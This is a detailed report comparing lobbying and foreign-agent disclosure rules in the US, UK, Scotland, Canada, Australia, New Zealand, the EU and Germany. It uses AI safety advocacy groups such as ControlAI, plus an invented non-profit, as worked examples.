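POGO's growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $4.7 million in the third quarter of 2025, nearly 40 times as much as the AI Policy Network. Other safety groups were lobbying too, which narrows the gap, but the companies' total leaves out Meta, Google and the trade associations. One of those associations, the Data Center Coalition, spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

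Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI's advocacy arm, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, and Anthropic, which outspent OpenAI in the second quarter, endorsed California's SB 53.

The companies also lobby on many issues besides AI safety. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists defence procurement and AI in health care among Anthropic's issues for the second quarter, and copyright, cloud computing and privacy among OpenAI's. A company doesn't have to report its spending by issue, so outsiders can't calculate how much it spent on frontier AI rules. Safety groups spend nearly all of their budgets on that subject, so the gap between companies' and safety groups' spending on it is smaller than the gap in their total spending, by an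 unknown amount.

According to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all those on the federal register, reported working on AI at least once in 2025, and the vast majority represented corporate interests. Public Citizen counts data centres and self-driving cars as AI issues, which raises the number. It is also a party to the dispute, since it signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate.

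### California and New York

The LDA excludes lobbying of state governments, so under its definitions groups' federal reports don't cover their work for SB 1047 and SB 53 in California or the RAISE Act in New York. Both states have their own lobbying registers.

In California, an employee becomes a lobbyist by spending at least a third of their paid time in a calendar month communicating directly with state officials to influence them. Time spent preparing doesn't count. Steady Hand's policy director, who spends a quarter of her time lobbying, would not qualify. A consultant becomes a lobbyist by earning $2,000 in a month for such communication. An organisation without a lobbyist must still file reports if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter on influencing state decisions, including the cost of urging the public to contact officials. The email campaign, which the LDA doesn't cover, would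 therefore have had to be reported in California.

In New York, an organisation must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $5,000 in a year on lobbying, including grassroots lobbying, whatever share of working time the lobbying takes. A small group could easily have to register there even if it never has to register federally. Lobbyists in New York must report every two months and state which person, agency or legislative body they lobbied. Some of their clients must also name large donors.

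### How well the federal law is enforced

Each year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checks a sample of federal lobbying reports. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimates that lobbyists could document the income or expenses they had reported in 94 per cent of cases. But about 22 per cent of reports may have left out a past government job that they should have listed.

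These figures cover only those who file. The law doesn't require GAO to look for organisations that should have registered but didn't, so nobody knows how many there are. A group that splits its meetings among part-time lobbyists, or ignores the law, won't appear in the sample.

The Clerk and the Secretary of the Senate can't punish anyone. If a lobbyist misses a report, the two offices send a letter, and after 60 days without an adequate reply they refer the case to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. That office had received 12,391 referrals for the filing years 2016 to 2025, and the lobbyists had since filed the missing reports in about 46 per cent of them. Many of the other cases involve people who no longer work for the firm. An earlier GAO audit, which counted only missing quarterly reports, found that about 63 per cent of 3,566 referrals were still pending at the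 end of 2024.

A knowing violation can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and a knowing and corrupt one can bring up to five years in prison. The US Attorney's Office reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist under the act in 2025. It told GAO that it had enough resources, which consisted of one full-time coordinator, three part-time paralegals, and prosecutors as needed. Its only full-time civil investigator for these cases retired that year. In the four quarters GAO sampled, lobbyists filed more than 71,000 quarterly reports.

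## What must a group disclose in Britain, Canada and other countries?

A British advocacy group can send its own staff to brief every member of Parliament, including ministers, without registering as a lobbyist. In Canada the same group must register once its employees have spent eight hours on lobbying within four weeks. In Germany it would probably also have to name its largest donors.

### Why the British register leaves out a group's own staff

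The Transparency of Lobbying, Non-Party Campaigning and Trade Union Administration Act 2014 set up a register for consultant lobbyists only. According to the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Summary of investigation*, the act applies to a VAT-registered company or individual who communicates with a minister or permanent secretary on behalf of a paying client. (VAT is Britain's sales tax, and a permanent secretary is the top civil servant in a department.)

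The government that proposed the act reasoned that ministers already published their meetings with outside organisations, so anyone could see from a department's records that a minister had met Google, for example. But if a minister met a consultancy, the public might not learn who was paying it. The register was meant to provide that information.

Suppose a British non-profit wants the government to require audits of frontier models. What it has to disclose depends on who makes the request and who receives it:

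- If its policy director writes to a minister, she doesn't have to register, because she works for the organisation she speaks for.
- If it pays a VAT-registered consultancy to write to the minister, the consultancy must register and name the non-profit as a client.
- If the consultancy writes to 50 backbench MPs instead, the act doesn't apply, because they are not ministers.
- If the consultancy phones the minister's special adviser, a political appointee, the act doesn't apply either.

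lgonza reports that ControlAI's staff have briefed the prime minister's office, backbenchers and peers. They didn't have to register to do this because they were employees.

Even consultants disclose little. Each quarter they list the clients they lobbied for, but not whom they contacted or what they discussed. In *Message from Harry Rich*, written as his term as registrar ended, Rich (2025) asked ministers to require those details and to extend the act to special advisers. He also asked them to deal with the exemptions for businesses that aren't registered for VAT and for lobbying that is "incidental" to a firm's main work.

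In 2025, the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists cleared an organisation called LIF of unregistered lobbying because it wasn't registered for VAT and was therefore exempt. The office also cleared the advisory firm Hakluyt that year, based on written information and assurances. The registrar can impose fines of up to £7,500.

At most 4 per cent of the organisations in departments' published records are on the register, according to Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026). Campaigners often say that the register covers only 4 per cent of lobbyists, but the research behind that figure counted only organisations in those records. Nobody knows what share of all lobbying the register covers, because most contacts with MPs and advisers leave no public record.

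### What ministers' meeting records show

British government departments publish quarterly lists of their ministers' meetings with outside organisations, with a brief note of each meeting's purpose. Using these lists, lgonza counted 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its allies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology held 314 of them, or about five a week. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 in total.

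lgonza puts the ratio of industry to other voices at that department at 8.7 to 1. This doesn't quite fit the other figures, since 8.7 times 28 is about 244, not 314. The remaining 70 meetings may have been with allies of the industry that aren't companies. The imbalance is large either way, though a technology department would naturally meet many technology firms, and a meeting doesn't prove that a minister changed his or her mind.

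Transparency International UK's separate count, which also includes Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament, found 42 AI-related contacts in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025. Some of this growth must have happened because ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 gave companies that had been meeting ministers for years a reason to talk about AI.

Both counts are probably too low, because ministers don't have to report WhatsApp messages, emails or unplanned phone calls. Transparency International UK cites messages in which the software company Palantir lobbied a health minister about records held by family doctors. The messages became public only through a freedom of information request. Special advisers don't have to declare contacts with lobbyists either. The Guardian reported in May 2026 that one aide to the prime minister had held 16 undisclosed meetings with large American technology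 companies.

Departments' descriptions of meetings are also vague. According to Transparency International UK, "to discuss the industrial strategy" and "to discuss trade strategy" were among the most common in 2025. A reader looking for meetings about AI would miss any labelled this way. Research for a government review, summarised by Local Government Lawyer, found that departments had become more punctual since late 2024 but still had "enormous room for improvement".

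These gaps undermine the original case for a narrow register, because leaving out in-house lobbyists makes sense only if the public can find their meetings in the departments' records.

An AI safety group appears in these records only when a minister agrees to meet it. ControlAI reports more than 160 meetings with parliamentarians and others up to May 2026. Less than 1 per cent of them appear in the official record.

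British MPs have to register gifts and hospitality worth more than £300 from one source. If a group paid for an MP's trip to a conference, the trip would appear in the register, but a free briefing in the MP's office normally would not.

### Groups that support all-party parliamentary groups

All-party parliamentary groups are informal groups of MPs and peers who share an interest in a subject. An outside organisation often serves as the secretariat, arranging meetings, finding speakers and helping write reports. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, has built much of its influence this way, according to lgonza. An AI safety group that ran a secretariat could have its experts address several legislators at once, and the reports it helped write would carry the parliamentary group's name.

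Parliament's own rules provide most of the transparency. Each all-party group must register, name its officers and secretariat, and declare benefits worth more than £1,500 in a year from any one source. These disclosures show who runs the group, but not necessarily who wrote a particular report.

The 2014 act adds little. In 2023 the registrar investigated BIC, a provider of secretariats. This was probably the Big Innovation Centre, which has long served the all-party group on AI. BIC assured the registrar that the parliamentary officers handled all communications with ministers, so it had nothing to register. By this reasoning, a secretariat could draft a letter to a minister without registering, as long as an MP sent it.

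The difficulty has been known since at least March 2022, when the registrar consulted on secretariats and the "incidental" exemption. Spotlight on Corruption (2026), an anti-corruption group, noted this consultation in its evidence to the government's review.

### The 2026 proposals for a British register of all lobbyists

In March 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked the Ethics and Integrity Commission to review the lobbying rules. The commission is an advisory body on standards in public life. He acted after a scandal over Peter Mandelson, whom he had dismissed as ambassador to Washington. The commission reported on 9 July. Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026) and Allott (2026), in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, set out its main recommendations:

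- Everyone who lobbies the government would have to register, including in-house staff, organisations without VAT registration and those for whom lobbying is incidental.
- The rules would cover contacts with special advisers and with senior civil servants down to the rank of director, as well as ministers and permanent secretaries.
- Lobbyists would report their meetings, their subjects and how their organisation is funded.
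- Officials would refuse meetings about lobbying matters with organisations that hadn't registered.
- Departments would submit their own meeting records monthly, including special advisers' meetings and contacts through WhatsApp, and the government would publish them within two months on the same website as the lobbyists' reports.
- The maximum fine would rise, perhaps to £75,000.

A group such as ControlAI would have to register and say how it is funded before it could meet a minister or brief the prime minister's advisers. But the commission left Parliament to set the rules for lobbying MPs and peers, so the group could still brief a hundred backbenchers and draft an amendment for one of them without reporting any of it. Spotlight on Corruption wants Parliament to close this gap at least for opposition leaders and frontbench spokespeople.

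Baroness Hayter, a Labour peer, had already introduced a narrower private member's bill in the House of Lords to extend the 2014 act to in-house lobbyists. At its second reading on 3 July, she pointed out that a small pressure group that hires a consultant appears on the register, while a drinks or defence company that sends its own chief executive does not, according to Hansard's *Lobbying Transparency (In-house Lobbyists) Bill [HL]* (2026). She said the British register had just under 300 entries, compared with 1,500 in Scotland and 8,000 in Canada.

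The Conservative front bench agreed with the bill's principle but opposed it as drafted. Its speaker said that the bill left the £1,000 annual registration fee unchanged. He feared that charities and small businesses would stop talking to ministers, and that the registrar, who had three staff, couldn't handle the extra work. He also complained that a public affairs firm acting for the Chartered Institute of Public Relations, which supports the bill, had emailed peers to ask them to speak in favour of it.

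The fee is a fair objection for a volunteer group such as a local branch of PauseAI, which might otherwise have no reason to spend the money. It matters much less for a group that pays three full-time advisers to brief politicians. The commission answered the objection with a sliding scale of fees, and the government could add one to Hayter's bill too.

The government promised in March to publish a response to the review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ethics and Integrity Commission and Lobbying* (2026). In October Doug Chalmers, who chairs the Ethics and Integrity Commission, wrote in its *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* that momentum for reform had slowed. By 24 November Andy Burnham's government still hadn't responded, as the Labour MP Phil Brickell complained in an article published by Geoghegan (2026), *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government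 waiting?* The 2014 rules therefore still apply.

Groups can disclose more than the law requires. The Chartered Institute of Public Relations runs a voluntary register open to in-house lobbyists. Unlock Democracy, which campaigns to change the law, is on the register, according to its *Government should seize chance to close lobbying loopholes and deliver full transparency* (2026).

### Scotland's exemption for small employers

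Scotland has had its own register since 2018, and Transparency International UK (2026) treats it as the standard the rest of Britain should meet. The register covers in-house staff as well as consultants. Under the Scottish act, lobbying means speaking face to face with a member of the Scottish Parliament (MSP), a Scottish minister, a special adviser or the permanent secretary about government or parliamentary business. Conversations by unpaid volunteers don't count.

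The organisation reports every six months whom it met, when and where, who spoke for it and what it wanted. This is far more than British consultants disclose. But written messages and ordinary phone calls don't count, and a video call counts only if the participants can see each other. A lobbyist can therefore avoid having to report a video call by turning off the camera. Transparency International UK calls this the "zoom loophole". It also objects that six months is long enough for a government to take a decision before the public learns who lobbied for it.

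An organisation with fewer than ten full-time equivalent employees is normally exempt. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time employees in 2025 and early 2026, according to lgonza, so it was close to this limit:

- With nine employees, it could brief MSPs face to face without registering.
- With ten or more, it would have to report each such briefing, unless another exemption applied.
- If its British company employed only some of the 9 to 15, and the others worked for its separate American organisation, the British company might still be below ten.

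The exemption does not cover a body that exists mainly to represent other people's interests, such as a trade association, which must register however small it is. ControlAI has no member companies to represent, but it claims to act for the public. Whether that counts is open to interpretation, so a cautious group would ask the registrar before relying on the exemption.

The question matters in practice because ControlAI also briefs members of the devolved legislatures. An adviser could give the same video briefing to an MP at Westminster and to a Member of the Scottish Parliament, and have to report only the Scottish one.

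In the Scottish data, Transparency International UK found 103 AI-related meetings between lobbyists and ministers or MSPs since 2022. The lobbyists argued for more use of AI or more AI infrastructure in 63 per cent of these meetings, and discussed AI's risks in 9 per cent. Nobody can work out similar percentages for MPs at Westminster.

### Canada's eight-hour threshold

Canada's Lobbying Act covers consultants and in-house lobbyists, whether they work for companies or non-profits. It applies to contact with nearly everyone in federal government, from ministers to backbench MPs and civil servants. A consultant must register within ten days of agreeing to lobby for a client. An organisation that uses its own staff must register if their combined lobbying would amount to a "significant part" of one employee's duties.

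Until January 2026, the commissioner of lobbying took this to mean 20 per cent of a person's working time, or about 32 hours a month. Since 19 January, the threshold has been eight hours in any four consecutive weeks. The commissioner, Nancy Bélanger, lowered it by reinterpreting the act, without an amendment by Parliament, as Gowling WLG's *Surge In Federal Lobbying Registrations Projected With Lowered Registration Threshold* (2026) explains.

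The hours add up across all employees. A half-hour meeting attended by four of them uses two of the eight hours, according to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms. CFIB's *New Federal Lobbying Registry Rules Might Consider You a Lobbyist*, a guide for small businesses that the commissioner's office checked, sets out what else counts:

| Counts towards the eight hours | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
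| Meetings by phone, by video or in person | Submissions to parliamentary committees |
| Research, briefing notes, emails and letters prepared for officials | Simple requests for information |
| Internal meetings to plan the lobbying | Questions about how an existing law applies |
| Campaigns that urge the public to contact the government | Press releases that don't encourage public pressure |

Travel time no longer counts toward the hours that can require a group to register. Time that staff spend planning an email campaign and writing its messages does count, so a group may have to register even if none of its staff ever meets an MP.

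### One employee and 34 legislators

Samuel Buteau briefed 34 legislators for ControlAI in February 2026, a four-week period. If each briefing lasted half an hour, he spent 17 hours talking to legislators, more than twice the eight-hour threshold, not counting preparation. At the 45 minutes that ControlAI allows for a British briefing, the total would be 25.5 hours.

Under the old rule, the 17 hours alone would not have been enough. To reach 32 hours, he would also have needed 15 hours of preparation, or about 26 minutes per meeting.

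Whether ControlAI had to register also depends on what Buteau asked for. A talk that only explained how AI systems work would not be about a bill, policy or programme, so it wouldn't count. But a request that Canada seek an international ban on superintelligence concerns government policy. If he asked for that, ControlAI would have had to register.

An organisation has two months to register after it reaches the threshold. If Buteau spread his meetings evenly over February, he reached the threshold around the middle of the month, and ControlAI had until about mid-April to register, unless it had already done so. Its most senior paid officer, not Buteau, would be responsible for registering. If Buteau were a contractor and not an employee, he would have to register himself within ten days, and the eight-hour threshold would not apply.

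Registered organisations must also file monthly communication reports by the 15th of the following month. They must report each prearranged, spoken conversation with a "designated public office holder" about a matter the act covers. According to the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada, these office holders include ministers, their staff, senior civil servants, MPs and senators. The public can look up the official's name, the date and the subject. If ControlAI had been registered and had arranged the 34 February briefings itself, it would have had to report all of them.

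The group doesn't have to list individual emails or chance conversations. It also doesn't have to file a monthly report on a meeting that a senator asked for, as long as they discuss policy and not a grant to the group. CFIB describes the monthly reports as a duty of registered organisations, so a group that takes the full two months to register may not have to report its first briefings.

The registration names every employee who lobbies. It lists the bills or policies they discuss, the institutions they contact and whether they use appeals to the public. Organisations must disclose money from Canadian and foreign governments, but not from private donors. A foundation could therefore pay for a group's entire Canadian campaign without appearing on the form.

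Canadian law is stricter for non-profits than for companies in one respect. Former MPs, senators and ministers may not lobby for five years after leaving office. According to Gowling WLG, a company may still employ one of them to lobby if the work stays below the "significant part" threshold, but a non-profit may not employ them to lobby at all. A non-profit therefore couldn't hire lobbyists straight from Parliament, as some American groups do from Congress.

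Failure to register can lead to a fine of up to C$200,000 or up to two years in prison. Nearly 8,900 people registered as lobbyists at some point in the 2024–25 fiscal year, according to the commissioner's figures, reported by Gowling WLG. Of these, 4,290 worked for organisations, which include charities and trade associations, and 2,924 worked for corporations. The new threshold should raise both numbers.

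Parliament may still change the act. The House of Commons ethics committee, which also held the hearings on AI, is reviewing it and heard from British Columbia's registrar of lobbyists in April 2026. Like Scotland, British Columbia exempts some small organisations, but it does not exempt those whose main purpose is to promote an issue. An AI safety group with three employees could therefore have to register there.

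### Australia and New Zealand

Australia's federal register, like Britain's, covers consultants who lobby for clients, so an advocacy group's own staff don't have to register. The rules come from a government code of conduct, not a statute. Senator David Pocock and Monique Ryan MP have introduced bills that would cover in-house lobbyists and contacts with all parliamentarians, and add enforceable penalties, according to the Parliament of Australia (2026). Parliamentarians can sponsor passes that let lobbyists walk unescorted through the private areas of Parliament House. A small group without a sponsor has to make appointments.

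New Zealand has no lobbying register, only a voluntary code for lobbyists. Ministers publish their diaries, so a group's meeting with a minister should become public, but a meeting with a backbencher usually doesn't.

### The European Union and Germany ask about money

The European Union's Transparency Register covers attempts to influence the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Companies, non-profits and consultancies use it, and it has no minimum number of hours or employees. No law forces them to join, but they can't meet a commissioner or get a long-term pass to the Parliament without registering. The Future of Life Institute, which lobbied on the AI Act, is on the register.

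A non-profit that doesn't represent commercial interests must disclose its total budget and its main types of funding. It must also name any contributor that gave more than €10,000 and more than 10 per cent of the budget. A group with a budget of €2 million must therefore name everyone who gave over €200,000. It could leave a donor of €150,000 unnamed, though that would pay for at least one full-time lobbyist.

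Members of the European Parliament also publish their meetings with lobbyists. If a group briefed 34 members, the public could see the names of both sides in each meeting, as in Canada, as well as the group's largest funders.

Germany went further by passing a statute, which took effect in 2022 and became stricter in March 2024. It covers contacts with members of the Bundestag (the lower house of parliament), their staff, and the federal government down to the heads of units in ministries. An organisation must register if it lobbies regularly, plans to do so over the long term, or has made more than 30 contacts in three months. Buteau's 34 briefings would have exceeded the 30-contact threshold within one month.

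Germany requires registrants to report their lobbying expenses, name the bills they want to influence and upload their main position papers. They must also name donors who gave more than €10,000 in a year if the gift made up more than 10 per cent of all donations. Breaches can bring fines of up to €50,000. ControlAI has begun to campaign in Germany and would come under these rules if it made a sustained effort to brief members of the Bundestag.

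The position papers are the most useful part of the German register for judging a campaign. A group that sends legislators a substantial paper on a bill generally has to publish it, so anyone can compare the paper with the amendment that follows.

When large donors must be disclosed, some people give less, or nothing, because their names will become public, and a small group can depend on a single foundation. The thresholds keep most individual donors' names private, while groups must name the few donors who could close them by withdrawing their money. The same thresholds apply to think tanks funded by companies.

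The last column of the table concerns private donors.

| Place | Who registers | Which contacts count | Must funders be named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, current law | Consultants only | With ministers and permanent secretaries | No, but consultants name their clients |
| Britain, commission's proposal | Consultants and in-house lobbyists | Also with special advisers and senior civil servants; not with backbenchers | Organisations would state how they are funded |
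| Scotland | Consultants and in-house staff, with an exemption for most employers with fewer than ten staff | Face to face or by video with MSPs, ministers, special advisers and the permanent secretary | No |
| Canada | Consultants, and organisations whose staff lobby for eight hours in four weeks | With almost all federal politicians and officials, plus appeals to the public | Government funders only |
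| Australia, federal | Consultants only | With ministers, their staff and officials | No, but consultants name their clients |
| New Zealand | Nobody | None, though ministers publish their diaries | No |
| European Union | Anyone who wants the access that depends on registration | With the Parliament, Council and Commission | Yes, for non-profits, above €10,000 and 10 per cent of the budget |
| Germany | Anyone who lobbies regularly, long term or more than 30 times in three months | With the Bundestag and the federal government down to heads of unit | Yes, above €10,000 and 10 per cent of donations |

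## What changes when the group or its money is foreign?

An employee of a British non-profit can hold one meeting in Washington without registering under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), because a single contact doesn't make anyone a lobbyist. But the same meeting can bring the employee under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which has no minimum number of contacts. FARA, which Congress passed in 1938 to expose foreign propaganda, requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. Private foreign organisations count as foreign principals.

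FARA requires much more disclosure than the LDA. Agents must report their political contacts in detail, file copies of the material they distribute and label it as the work of a foreign agent. *The Foreign Agents Registration Act (“FARA”)* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, puts the number of registered agents at only about 550 and attributes the low number to exemptions and widespread non-compliance.

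### How FARA works

The foreign principal can be a government, a political party, an organisation formed or based abroad, or an individual outside the United States. A British company limited by guarantee qualifies even if no government funds or controls it.

An agent is someone who works for the principal as an employee or representative, or who acts at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of the principal. A group can be an agent without a contract or a fee, but merely agreeing with a foreign ally does not make it one. Lawyers argue most about the word "request". In 1982 a federal appeals court read it as something between a command and a plea, and the Justice Department has said it looks for evidence of "tasking".

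The agent must also do work that FARA covers. The broadest category, political activities, includes any activity meant or expected to influence American officials or part of the public on American policy. Replies to a published call for comments, such as ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), don't count as lobbying contacts under the LDA, but they can be political activities under FARA.

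Four exemptions matter to non-profits:

- **LDA registration.** An agent of a private foreign principal is exempt if the agent has done some lobbying for that principal and has registered under the LDA for it. The exemption doesn't apply if a foreign government or party is the client or the principal beneficiary.
- **Academic work.** This exemption covers people engaged solely in religious, scholarly, scientific or artistic pursuits. A think tank loses it once it engages in political activities.
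- **Private trade.** This exemption covers non-political commercial work, so it rarely helps an advocacy group.
- **No predominant foreign interest.** FARA exempts "other activities not serving predominantly a foreign interest", a phrase that lawyers read in different ways.

Whoever claims an exemption has to prove that it applies, as Cohen, Petersen and Burbage, in *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, point out.

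The LDA exemption is the most useful of the four because since 1998 agents have been able to use it without meeting the LDA's thresholds. A small group can register under the LDA voluntarily and avoid FARA's heavier duties, so the public learns less about whom the group met. In 2022 the Justice Department asked Congress to repeal the exemption, but Congress has not done so.

### What has changed since 2025

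In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration proposed new rules in the Department of Justice's *Amending and Clarifying Foreign Agents Registration Act Regulations*. Under these rules, officials would weigh all the circumstances to decide whether work mainly served a foreign or a domestic interest. In August 2026, the Trump administration said it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all" of these proposals, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). The administration gave no date. Three months earlier, the law firm Saul Ewing had thought changes unlikely in the near term (*2025 FARA Report*, 2026).

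The Trump administration has sent mixed signals about enforcing FARA. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under the law to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors" and told the Justice Department's FARA office to focus on civil enforcement and guidance. That September, President Trump ordered agencies to use FARA against groups with foreign ties that his administration associates with political violence or intimidation.

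Most public FARA enforcement in 2025 continued cases that began under the previous administration, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). In May 2026, former congressman David Rivera was convicted of secretly lobbying for interests tied to Venezuela's government. Prosecutors said he received millions of dollars. His case has little in common with that of a non-profit that openly asks senators to regulate AI.

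In mid-September 2026, the Justice Department warned the public about the penalties for unregistered foreign agents. Klippenstein (2026) reports in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* that the warning covered any public activity, including demonstrations, that furthers a foreign power's goals. Trump had begun posting about a "conspiracy" against AI two days earlier, and Klippenstein infers from this timing that critics of AI were the target, though the warning named no protest. A press release can't change the statute, and under the statute, someone who helps a foreign country's cause is an agent only if a foreign principal requested or directed the work.

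### A British non-profit that sends its own staff

ControlAI's British and American bodies provide realistic facts for testing these rules. Nothing documented suggests that either has broken them.

In early 2024 ControlAI used an American firm, Chamber Hill Strategies of Virginia. The firm reported $20,000 for lobbying both chambers of Congress for "Control AI", which it listed as a British client (U.S. Senate, 2024). It gave four bills on deepfakes and AI imitations of people as examples of its work. By registering under the LDA for this client, the firm met the main condition for the FARA exemption.

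Suppose instead that a British non-profit sends its own adviser to ask ten congressional offices to support a ban on superintelligence. Under FARA, she is the non-profit's agent because she is its employee, and her briefings are political activities. If the non-profit registers under the LDA and lists her as a lobbyist, it can normally rely on FARA's exemption for registered lobbyists. But if she spends only a tenth of her time on lobbying, the LDA doesn't require registration, and a non-profit that checks only the LDA could miss its duty under FARA.

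An American public relations firm that only places advertisements for the British non-profit does no lobbying, so it can't use the LDA exemption.

Lawyers disagree about whether FARA applies if the adviser briefs the offices by video from London. The act covers only activities "within the United States", and many practitioners rely heavily on those words. The Justice Department rejected a similar argument in 2017, when it advised that being physically outside the country was not enough to avoid registration. Covington notes that no federal court has ruled on the department's broad reading.

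If British officials asked the non-profit to win senators' support for Britain's Manchester Compact, the British government would probably be the principal beneficiary and the LDA exemption would no longer apply. The non-profit would have a stronger claim to the exemption if it supported the compact for its own reasons and took no instructions from the government.

An unregistered group might also claim an exemption by arguing that preventing human extinction is not predominantly a foreign interest. Covington thinks this exemption may be more flexible for non-profits than the academic one, but Venable's *From Low Priority to High Stakes Executive Action* (2025) warns that people who work with foreign non-profits or donors can no longer assume that it covers their advocacy. Since LDA registration is fairly easy, a group that lobbies Congress has little reason to depend on this uncertain argument.

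### A separate American affiliate

Control AI US, Inc. has been registered under the LDA as its own client since 1 July 2025, about when ControlAI says its briefings in Congress began. An American corporation headquartered in Washington is not a foreign principal, and its employees don't become foreign agents just because it has a British sister organisation. But Control AI US would be a foreign agent if it lobbied at the British company's request or under its direction.

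Lawyers would ask who appoints the American affiliate's board, who approves its budget and who decides what its staff say to Congress. ControlAI lists one team and one chief executive, Andrea Miotti, for Britain and the United States, and a separate director, Connor Leahy, for the American work. Sharing a chief executive is evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show that the British company directs the American staff. Miotti could instruct them as an officer of the American corporation, and the board's minutes might show which role he was acting in.

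If an affiliate acted for its British sister, registering only for itself might not be enough, because FARA's exemption requires an LDA registration connected with the work for that particular foreign principal. Covington warns of a similar problem for companies that arrange meetings for a foreign business partner, since their own registration probably doesn't cover the partner. On the LDA form, registrants list foreign entities that control or largely finance the client's activities, and foreign affiliates with a direct interest in the lobbying. Naming the British company there would make the connection public and strengthen the claim to an exemption.

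The affiliate could avoid most of this doubt by making its own decisions and recording them. It could still share research and take part in joint campaigns with the British company, as long as the affiliate's board and staff took no instructions from the company.

### An American group with a foreign donor

Steady Hand, the invented 501(c)(4) that wants audits of frontier models, might receive $500,000 from an entrepreneur in Toronto. He is a foreign principal under FARA because he is a foreigner outside the United States, but the gift alone doesn't make Steady Hand his agent. When Congress amended the law in 1966, a House committee explained that a group can accept a genuine subsidy without registering if the donor doesn't direct or control it.

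The terms of the gift and the donor's later conduct decide the case:

- If he gives the money without restrictions and leaves all decisions to Steady Hand, the group is not his agent.
- If he funds a project on audits that Steady Hand designed, it is probably not his agent either, though a lawyer would want the grant letter to leave the positions and tactics to the group.
- If he pays on condition that Steady Hand oppose a particular preemption bill, or later asks it to lobby a particular senator, he has probably made a request under FARA. Steady Hand would then need an exemption, such as an LDA registration that covers its work for him.

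Lawyers can reasonably disagree about a donor who says at a dinner that somebody ought to speak to the senator. He sounds more like he is expressing a wish than telling someone to do it, but the remark might look different if he renewed his grant a week after the meeting with the senator.

Separate election laws bar most foreign nationals from paying for American election campaigns, even indirectly. Steady Hand could not pass the Canadian's money to a super PAC.

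Germany's lobbying register has an entry for ControlAI at a Washington address. The entry lists donations of between €110,001 and €120,000 for February to December 2025 (Bundestag, 2026). It names one donor, Secure Future Research, whose unrestricted gift was in the same range, but doesn't give the donor's nationality. Unrestricted funding is evidence against an agency relationship wherever the donor is based, although it can't rule out informal requests.

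### Allegations of foreign influence

The clearest official accusation against an AI policy group came in November 2024, when Senator Ted Cruz argued that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research non-profit, should register under FARA. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he asked the Justice Department for records on GovAI and wrote that its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington, answered federal requests for comments and spoken at a Senate forum. GovAI was also about to co-host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

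Cruz made a good point that GovAI would lose the academic exemption if it engaged in political activities. He also described its American branch as a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office. If that description is accurate, it would be harder to argue that an independent American body did the work.

His account of agency was weaker. He called GovAI a foreign principal but didn't identify which of its employees or contractors should register as its agents. If he meant that GovAI itself was acting for the British government, he needed evidence that officials had directed or requested its work, and co-hosting a conference doesn't show that. His shortened version of the statute also made foreign financing sound sufficient, but FARA covers someone who acts at the request of a person whom a foreign principal finances in major part, not everyone who receives foreign money.

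There is no documented finding that GovAI broke the law. The legal question depends on who in GovAI did what and at whose request, not on the motives of Cruz, who was a leading opponent of European-style AI rules.

The accusations of 2026 are about data centres. On 10 June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts, led by the Chinese Communist Party, to manipulate American policy on them (Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton to DOJ* (2026)). Klippenstein reports that Cotton's main example was the network of left-wing non-profits linked to Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. In September Representatives Jason Smith and John Moolenaar alleged that China was using American tax-exempt groups against data centres (Nomani and Mizell's *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (2026)).

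None of this is evidence against the AI safety groups. No documented inquiry has found that an AI safety advocacy group took money from a foreign government to influence American policy. ControlAI doesn't support moratoriums on data centres, but Trump has attacked "the people that say AI is going to destroy the World" together with opponents of data centres, so the groups have reason to keep careful records of money and requests from abroad.

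### Britain, Australia and Canada

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, in force since July 2025, covers political influence work directed by a foreign power. An arrangement with a private foreign organisation doesn't count unless a foreign power is behind it. An early version of the legislation would have covered private organisations too, but the government narrowed it in 2023 after businesses, universities and charities objected. A stricter tier covers a much wider range of activities for governments that ministers specify, initially Russia and Iran.

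An American charity can therefore send its staff to brief MPs without registering under the scheme, while a British charity that sends staff to brief members of Congress must register under FARA unless an exemption applies. But if American officials directed a British group to persuade MPs to reject a ban on superintelligence, the group would have to register the arrangement within 28 days.

Australia's scheme, which started in December 2018, covers foreign governments, bodies and individuals related to them, and foreign political organisations, including those that exist primarily to pursue political objectives. An Australian who lobbied at the request of a foreign AI advocacy group might have to register, depending on whether reducing AI risk counts as a political objective. A foreign technology company without government ties would normally fall outside the scheme, so Australia could treat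 an advocacy group more strictly than its corporate opponents.

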